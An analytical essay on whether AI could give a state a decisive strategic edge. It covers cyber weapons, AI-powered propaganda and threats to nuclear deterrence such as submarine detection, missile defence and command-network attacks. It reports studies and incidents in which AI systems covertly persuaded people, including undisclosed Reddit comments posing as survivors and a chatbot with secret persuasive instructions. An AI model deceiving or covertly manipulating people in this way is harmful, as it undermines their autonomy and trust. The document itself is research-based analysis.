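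The attacker would not know what its weapon would do either. A navy can test a missile on a target ship, but a state can't test an attack on a rival's whole economy without carrying it out. Some of its exploits would have stopped working since it last checked them, and others might spread to neutral countries or the attacker's own, as the 2017 attack on Ukraine spread to Russian companies. A cautious leader would be reluctant to base a war plan on a weapon with such uncertain effects.

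A cyber attack is more valuable as part of a larger attack. If it disables air defences for an hour, the attacker needs aircraft that can arrive within that hour. States can also use cyber attacks to steal weapon designs, which would help a state that is behind more than the one that leads. But a cyber attack can't occupy territory, and a country without electricity still has its army and missiles. A nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the attacker could disable the systems that control them.

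## Influence operations

Even if a country's army and missiles survive a cyber attack, it may decide not to use them, or decide too late. Influence operations try to bring this about by swaying voters, soldiers, officials or allied governments. Experiments have shown that AI can change people's political views in a few minutes of conversation. Several states already use AI in their propaganda, but there is no public evidence that any has used AI to hold such conversations with large numbers of a rival's citizens.

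### From writing a message to changing what people do

Propaganda has an effect only if someone produces it, people notice it, it changes their minds, and they act differently. Suppose a state wants railway workers in a rival country to refuse to load military trains. A model can write a million posts against the war in an afternoon, but most of the workers will never see one. Some of those who do will start to doubt the war, and most of the doubters will still load the trains, because they could be fired for refusing.

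AI has made the messages used in influence operations almost free to write. A state that redirected compute from AI research could also train models to persuade, test messages on real or simulated audiences, tailor arguments to individuals, and hold millions of conversations at once.

Testing is much harder here than in the search for software flaws, because persuasive messages have to be tested on people. Suppose a state measures opinions on a 100-point scale, and answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the message. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference between the effects of two messages, it would need to test each on about 6,300 people. At three dollars a person, the comparison would cost about $38,000.

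Simulated audiences are far cheaper than real ones. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, though it tended to exaggerate their size. Predictions this accurate are good enough to screen out weak messages, at least for Americans answering surveys in peacetime. A state could also test messages on users of an app it controls. But an app records clicks and viewing time, and a message that gets people to click may not change what they believe.

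### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

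Conversations with the models moved opinion by about 9 points on average. They were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
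| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained the second model in the table, a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the arguing model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models.

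These results are discouraging for a state that hopes to persuade people by using more computing power. Ten times the training compute increased persuasiveness less than a method that a much poorer state could copy. The scarce resource was a large set of conversations with real people. Personal information also had a surprisingly small effect, given how many people fear propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. But the models had people's ages, politics and reasons for their views, and a state with their private messages might do better.

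Persuasive models were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for those who disagreed at the start, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. But lying didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. A propagandist could therefore rely on true but one-sided facts, which are harder for fact-checkers to challenge.

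Voters can be harder to persuade about real candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same day by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, describes experiments before elections in three countries. About 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because most Americans had held firm views of Trump for years. Even so, they were larger than those of typical video adverts, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

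### From opinions to actions

A state that wants to disrupt a rival needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave eight pence more to the group behind the petition.

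Across 15 combinations of model and method, the effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on whether they signed a petition. Presenting many facts had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. The models changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mostly from people who already agreed with it.

So AI may be better at getting sympathisers to act than at winning over other people and getting them to act. This could suit a foreign state, because nearly every country has a minority that already opposes a given war or alliance. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could get anyone to join an illegal strike or ignore a call-up order.

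### The secret experiment on Reddit

One experiment tested AI on people who had not agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over four months on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In some cases another model first guessed a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

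Users of the forum give an award to comments that change their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned this award three to six times as often as human comments did. Nobody was paid to read the comments, so this is some evidence that AI can persuade people in ordinary online life. But users of this forum ask for counter-arguments, which few people do elsewhere, and the human average includes many careless comments.

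The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not consented to the study. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to tell participants as much as possible, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists have had little chance to check the result.

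### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Paid experiments ensure that participants see the model's arguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee. Its participants, 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, first spent four weeks getting used to a purpose-built chatbot. Over the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

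The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. The campaign shifted it by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Those who did see it changed their views only slightly more than the whole group did, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a proper argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

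The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate survey that required people to discuss basic income, Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their views by 0.82 standard deviations and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. In another test on the same platform, paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of this change remained three weeks later.

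A determined state might do better than Velez and colleagues, who kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. It could train a model to persuade, as in the *Science* study, but it would still need foreigners to use that model. If they downloaded a Chinese model and ran it themselves, the Chinese government could not change its instructions, so any bias would have to come from its training. Outsiders could test such a model with the same questions year after year and might well find the bias.

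### What states have done

The most detailed public plans for AI propaganda come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed its internal documents in August 2025. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the 399 pages of documents describe a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System". In a discussion with the researchers, Lawfare described a system that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates convincing fake people.

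GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to the researchers. Defense One (2025) reports that it appears to have worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places it among several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party sway opinion abroad. The documents are good evidence of what China's propaganda contractors want to build, but weaker evidence that the system works, because a company selling propaganda has reason to exaggerate. In Taiwan's 2024 elections, the party Beijing most opposed kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament, and nobody can say whether GoLaxy affected either result.

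AI companies catch some operations when the operators use their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. The table lists other operations from that report and three more from OpenAI: *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

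| Operation and month of report | Method | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Rybar network, February | Posts and short comments on X and Telegram | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
| China-linked campaign on American data centres, June | Messages that exploited worries about energy prices | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity |
| Russian campaign, August | A supposed Israeli institute and an index that flattered Russia | Relatively small audiences |
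| Russian campaign in Latin America, October | A fake research centre, forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings | Fact-checks and official denials |
| Iranian campaign, October | Seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

The Latin American campaign spread furthest. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put it in Category 5 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads, and it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Real researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what the centre published.

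The Iranian journalists also succeeded by getting into existing publications, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operation's social media comments attracted little attention. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's judgement that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI saved the operators some work, but they reached their audience by fooling editors and employees.

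Other companies' reports are broadly similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had found no breakthrough in influence operators' abilities by February. In May, the group described hostile users in general as moving towards "industrial-scale" AI, but this describes how much they use AI and is little evidence of how many people they reach. None of the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its strongest classes of model. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation in which Claude decided when more than 100 fake accounts should comment on, share or like posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

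These reports cover only the operations that the companies detected, so they probably leave out some of the best ones. A very large campaign would be hard to hide completely, though, because millions of people would have to see it.

### Attention is scarcer than compute

Suppose a state wants to move average opinion by one point in a country of 50 million voters. If a conversation moves a person by 10 points and a third of that effect lasts a month, the state needs conversations with 30 per cent of the voters, or 15 million people. Each conversation might take 3,000 tokens of replies, or 60,000 if the model writes 20 versions of every reply and sends the best. At the higher figure, the total is 900 billion tokens, which Colossus 2 could generate in about half a day on the earlier estimate. It would be much harder to get 15 million foreigners to argue about politics with a machine for nine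 minutes, and more chips would do little to help.

Propaganda also tends to reach people who already agree with it. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russian posts on Twitter during the 2016 American election and reported in 2023 that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures. These users were mostly committed Republicans, and the researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. AI could make fake accounts more convincing, but it would also increase the amount of material competing for the same attention.

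People who already ask chatbots for advice on work, health and money may start asking them how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from late September 2026 in which elections and voting came up in only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent. If those shares grew, a company or state that controlled a popular chatbot would have an audience that came to it willingly.

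In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. This fading matters less if a state can choose when to act, because a government trying to influence a vote only needs people to stay persuaded until polling day. But it has to reach them in the right week, when its opponents are also spending most.

Those opponents can respond. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news website that showed President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned people to expect such a fake, Zelensky quickly responded with a real video, and the troops kept fighting. The forgery was crude and a modern one would look much better, but a prepared government can still tell its soldiers which channels to trust. AI also helps defenders counter false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with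 AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Defenders have the same difficulty as attackers in getting people to take part in such conversations, but they start with more trust and control more of the local media.

### Delay and division

Influence operations are more promising when a state needs to sway only a few people, or to sway them for only a few days. NATO makes its main decisions by consensus, so one reluctant government can delay all the others. Some governments survive on a majority of two or three seats. An attacker that expected to seize an island in a week would benefit greatly if the parliament of one of the defender's allies spent that week arguing over a forged document or a real one its hackers had stolen.

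Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how much an influence campaign might disturb an alliance, and how hard it is to judge the campaign's effect. The constitutional court cancelled the election that December after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a little-known critic of NATO who had won the first round. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. A supporter of NATO won the new election in May 2025, so Romania stayed aligned with NATO, but it lost five months and a good deal of public trust.

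A state could also try to slow a rival's mobilisation by encouraging people who already oppose the war to protest, strike or fail to report for duty. The petition experiments suggest that sympathisers are the right people to approach. Even a few could cause delays if they worked at a key port or railway junction. But the state would not know in advance whether they would act, and their own government could replace or arrest them.

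An attack can also quickly undo years of messaging, including propaganda meant to prepare for it. Russia had long warned Finns against joining NATO, and in January 2022 only about 30 per cent of them wanted to. By May, after Russia invaded Ukraine, about 75 per cent did.

Influence operations are very unlikely to give a state a decisive advantage by themselves, although they could give other weapons more time to work. They are weakest against a nuclear deterrent, which depends on a few leaders and trained crews rather than on public opinion. A leader deciding whether to retaliate may have only minutes, and will probably spend them listening to advisers.

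## When a technical lead becomes a decisive advantage

The fourth premise is that the lead a state gained from redirected compute would be decisive even against nuclear powers. Propaganda is unlikely to stop a submarine crew from firing its missiles, so to impose its will on a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy the rival's missiles before launch, shoot them down in flight, or block the launch order. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few years in superintelligence would make this possible. Several nuclear specialists who have examined the problem in detail doubt it.

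### What counts as decisive

Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group run by KatjaGrace (2014), a member gave his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The fourth premise sets a slightly lower bar, requiring that one state can impose its will on all others at acceptable cost. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the bar depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. Threatening destruction is also easier than dominating. For example, North Korea could devastate Seoul but can't dictate how South Korea is governed.

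States with a technical lead often win something less than a decisive advantage. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it retake Nagorno-Karabakh but gave it no power over anyone else. The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in office for another 12 years. Greater wealth doesn't guarantee that a state can coerce another either. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but still have little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about.

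In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, he argues, it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak government fighting for its survival can outbid a strong one with less at stake.

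*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, is about superintelligence, but its two conditions for a decisive military advantage also apply to a state that redirects compute to weapons development with today's models. The state's military capability must make an extremely rapid leap, and the state must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. These conditions are hard to meet together because the equipment for stopping a nuclear attack could take years to build, giving the rival time to look for a way around it.

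### How much a lead is worth

Suppose a rival makes every advance the leader makes, but some months later. The gap between them, in years of ordinary progress, is then

gap = lead × speed-up of research.

A six-month lead at ten times the ordinary pace of research equals five years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison assumes a gap of 20 to 30 years. A state with a six-month lead would need to do research at 40 to 60 times the ordinary pace to open that gap. At ten times the ordinary pace, it would need a lead of two to three years.

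In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal pace. At that pace, the lead of one to three years he envisions would become a gap of about 10 to 30 years, so a one-year lead would fall well short of the 20 years or more in his own comparison. He also thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved explosively. For a three-month lead to be worth 20 years, research would have to go 80 times faster than normal.

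These gaps are in knowledge, but wars depend on the weapons that forces have. If each generation of weapons must go through testing, production and training before engineers can build on it, the weapons in service improve more slowly than the laboratories' knowledge. The table applies the speed-ups worked out earlier for a ten-year weapons programme.

| What AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Gap from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a 20-year gap |
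|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage, 40 times | 40 | 20 years | 6 months |
| Every stage, ten times | 10 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Design ten times, everything else three times | 3.8 | 23 months | 5 years |
| Design ten times, testing and production twice | 2.3 | 14 months | 9 years |
| Design ten times, nothing else | 1.37 | 8 months | 15 years |

Cyber weapons could come close to the upper rows, but missiles and submarines belong in the lower rows unless robots transform the factories. Nobody has measured a speed-up near 40 in weapons research. Even in AI research, the best model's efficiency score in TasteVal was only 2.3.

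The formula also assumes that the rival eventually speeds up. If it never did, a leader working ten times as fast would gain nine years on it every year and be 20 years ahead after about 27 months. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine go further. They expect even a small lead to keep growing once AI can do AI research, because the leader's better models build still better ones. That would remove the limit in the table, but only if the rival could neither copy the leader's methods nor automate its own research soon afterwards.

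### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner is right that the result was extraordinary. A paper published by NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, puts coalition deaths at 240, slightly below his figure of 292. That was about one soldier in 3,700, compared with between one in 50 and one in 20 in most earlier wars.

Better technology was only part of the reason for the coalition's low losses. US Marines who fought in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960, also lost very few people. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Biddle attributes the low losses to the way skill and technology worked together. Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Some piled loose sand around their tanks, which revealed their positions from far away and gave no protection. Coalition crews had the sights and guns to exploit such mistakes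 and the training to do it quickly. Biddle thinks that against a competent enemy, the coalition could have lost as many people as planners had feared before the war, even with the same weapons.

The weapons performed less well than television coverage suggested. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. It also warned that the war's unusual conditions limit what anyone can learn from it. The coalition had more than five months to assemble its forces, then bombed for 38 days before the main ground attack, and by then Iraqi divisions had lost 40 per cent of their strength.

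The figure of 20 to 30 years is also loose. Iraq had many tanks designed in the 1950s, but its best, the T-72, entered Soviet service in 1973, only seven years before the American M1. This could help Aschenbrenner's argument. If an army with good crews can destroy a weaker one with a lead of much less than 20 years, then the five years gained from a six-month lead might be enough to win a conventional war. Winning would be harder against a competent enemy, and a nuclear-armed one could respond to battlefield defeat by threatening the winner's cities.

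### What a disarming strike would require

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, see three ways a state could defeat a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The state could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or it could build defences that could stop whatever the rival fired. They think AI will help with parts of each but that deterrence will probably survive.

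Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the opposing view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silo-based missiles before they could be fired, and intercept anything that survived. It would also need leaders willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

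Missile defence and a first strike help each other, because the defence only has to intercept the missiles that survive the strike. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each. If the attacker has a chance *k* of destroying each missile on the ground and a chance *d* of intercepting each survivor, the chance that no warhead gets through is (*k* + (1 − *k*)*d*)¹⁰⁰.

| Destroyed on the ground | Survivors intercepted | Average number of warheads that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
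|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even in the fourth row, the attacker has a one in ten chance of losing a city, against an arsenal much smaller than Russia's. The formula assumes that each missile's outcome is independent of the others, but real failures tend to occur together. A rival's decoy that fools the attacker's sensors once will probably fool them everywhere on the same day.

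Strategists disagree about whether a strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's arsenal would be worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal makes little difference, because the rest would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a rival believed the United States could limit its losses this way, American threats would carry more weight. A state could therefore gain bargaining power before it could disarm a rival completely, though how much depends on what losses its leaders and their opponents consider acceptable.

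### Submarines

A navy hunting missile submarines first needs a signal it can pick out of the sea's noise. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI might combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of submarines' surface wakes. Pimpale also lists satellites carrying lasers, some of which could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. But the wakes are visible only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather.

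Pruet and colleagues apply their example, in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast from 2030, to the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines. The Navy plans to build twelve and keep them in service into the 2080s. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be about 50 years beyond anything the designers had reason to expect during the submarine's working life.

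That is a strong reason not to plan on submarines staying hidden for 60 years. But a state has to turn a scientific advance into a network of sensors before it can find any submarines. Suppose it wants to watch 100 million square kilometres of ocean with underwater drones, each of which can hear a submarine up to 10 kilometres away. It needs about 320,000 drones at any one time. At $1 million each, they would cost $320 billion, which a superpower could afford. If Pimpale is right about costs, they would cost a tenth of that. If the rival then makes its submarines quiet enough to halve the drones' range, each drone covers a quarter of the area, and the state needs about 1.3 million drones.

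The rival has other options, some of them simple. It can sabotage the drones or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the two countries could even put submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of any navy. Winter-Levy cites a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

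The leading state would have to trust the network completely, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Navies do not always adapt in time, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even so, American commanders never knew where all the submarines were well enough to attempt a disarming strike.

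### Mobile missiles and silos

Finding mobile launchers requires less new science. They are large trucks, and China parades some of them through Beijing, so intelligence agencies have plenty of pictures to train a model on. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI is good at searching this kind of data, and Winter-Levy accepts that it could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to watch or bomb.

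The attacker would still need enough radar satellites to follow every launcher through cloud and darkness, and missiles that arrive before the launchers move. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes and within 30 kilometres after half an hour. The second area is nine times as large, though roads and terrain would rule out much of it. Pimpale notes that submarines can fire missiles on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Missiles that steered themselves to a moving target would help even more.

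Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A state can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, build decoy trucks or drive faster. In a crisis it can attack the satellites. A country with much weaker AI could do most of this, so a lead in AI doesn't translate directly into a lead in finding hidden launchers. The attacker would also have to distinguish decoys from real launchers without seeing under the netting, and it would have no confirmed identifications to check its model against.

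Silos don't move, so the attacker only has to hit them. Missiles have become much more accurate, and Pimpale argues that future ones could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks leaders would be more willing to order an attack like this. But a state that detects the incoming missiles can fire its own before they land. To prevent this, the attacker would need to strike very quickly or confuse the warning systems for long enough.

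### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. At the same rate, 15 of 1,500 nuclear warheads would get through. Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop, because they travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that look like warheads. Winter-Levy mentions estimates that it would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years to build a system that might protect the United States from North Korea's missiles, but not from Russia's.

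The central technical problem is telling warheads from decoys. AI could improve this considerably if it had good data, but rivals have strong reasons to hide how their decoys behave, and they could even stage misleading missile tests for American sensors to record. The system would then need a huge number of interceptors. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

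His case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for another missile with what the other side pays to stop it. In his example a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, defence would be the better investment. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. If the rival also added nine convincing decoys to each missile, at $20,000 apiece, it would pay $1.18 million for ten objects that the defence must stop. Ten interceptors would cost $10 million at $1 million each, or $1 million at $100,000 each, so even with the hundredfold cut the defender would only roughly break even.

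Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cut comes from the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that reduction may be possible, because suppliers' prices include a lot of design and testing. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But a factory that makes thousands of interceptors already spreads its design costs over many units, so it has less to save than a small rocket company.

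A rival can also bypass missile defences. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities and leave them there. Better missile defences would give rivals more reason to consider such methods.

### Command systems

An attack on the enemy's command network needs the least new hardware and is the hardest part to assess. The American network alone has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radios. Any of them could contain flaws that an AI model would find. Winter-Levy considers such an attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. But the attacker has no copy of the software, so it would have to practise on a simulation of the network, and an attack that worked there might fail on the real network.

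States can make such attacks harder by keeping their most important systems off outside networks. Fearon adds that they could send orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes, which no model can predict. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Some countries could launch missiles even if nobody gave the order at the time. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to arrange retaliation if its leaders were killed.

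A successful cyber attack would therefore probably give the attacker only a limited time, perhaps hours, to destroy the weapons by other means. The attacker would need access to the rival's network beforehand, and each month inside it would give the rival another chance to notice. If the rival found foreign software in its nuclear command system, it might reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

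### When defences fall behind

The rival needs time to respond in every part of this contest. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial comparison is between how quickly AI produces a military advantage and how quickly other states adapt. If the advantage comes first, those states are vulnerable until they catch up. This would be more likely if AI improved very quickly or if a rival's government were slow or distracted.

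The most dangerous improvements might be those a rival can't see. A rival would notice hundreds of thousands of underwater drones or a new ring of satellites years before they were ready, but might not notice that an intelligence agency had learned to get much more from images and recordings it already had. Redirected compute suits this work, which needs chips and models but no factory. A sudden, secret improvement in finding mobile launchers is quite plausible because most of the data already exist. It is much less likely for submarines, because better analysis can't recover sounds that no sensor recorded.

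This is probably the strongest argument that deterrence could fail, but it requires several of the rival's forces to be vulnerable at the same time. A state that could locate every launcher for six months would gain little if the rival's submarines were safe during those months.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Specialists also disagree about how long a technical lead would last. The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz have argued that technologies developed by private companies for wide use tend to spread quickly, which would help weaker states' armed forces catch up. Horowitz added that the cost of compute might prevent this by limiting the best AI to the richest countries.

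Ding and Dafoe (2021) disagree in *Engines of Power*. They compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs many other inventions to be useful. Engineers had practical electric generators by the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on factory productivity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around it. Armed forces also took decades to put electricity to use. By 1914, about half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its guns electrically from one central position.

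A navy could not modernise just by buying electrical equipment. Russia was the first to use radio jamming in combat, in 1904, but it lacked the engineers and electrical industry to build on this. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, and that those that fall behind do not always catch up. *The Manhattan Trap* cites their work to support its claim that rivals could stay roughly level if AI spread gradually, although Ding and Dafoe argue something closer to the opposite.

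The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the models from what armed forces do with them. Models spread fast. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, have been only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber attacks. If weapons research went ten times faster and a rival's models were always that far behind, the leader would be three to six years ahead in research. The rival would still have to use its models to improve its forces, and it could lose more time or make some up while doing so.

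China is in a much better position to do this than Russia was in 1904. It has a huge manufacturing industry and, according to Aschenbrenner, added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A lasting American lead would need to come more from the number of advanced chips and how well the armed forces used them than from the models.

Theft could shorten a lead further. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A rival that stole the finished weights of an automated researcher, as Aschenbrenner fears, could start using it the same day. Chips are harder to steal in quantity, but the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and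 several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is about 3 per cent of Pruet and colleagues' figure for the United States. That many chips could run a serious weapons programme, but they wouldn't close the overall gap in compute.

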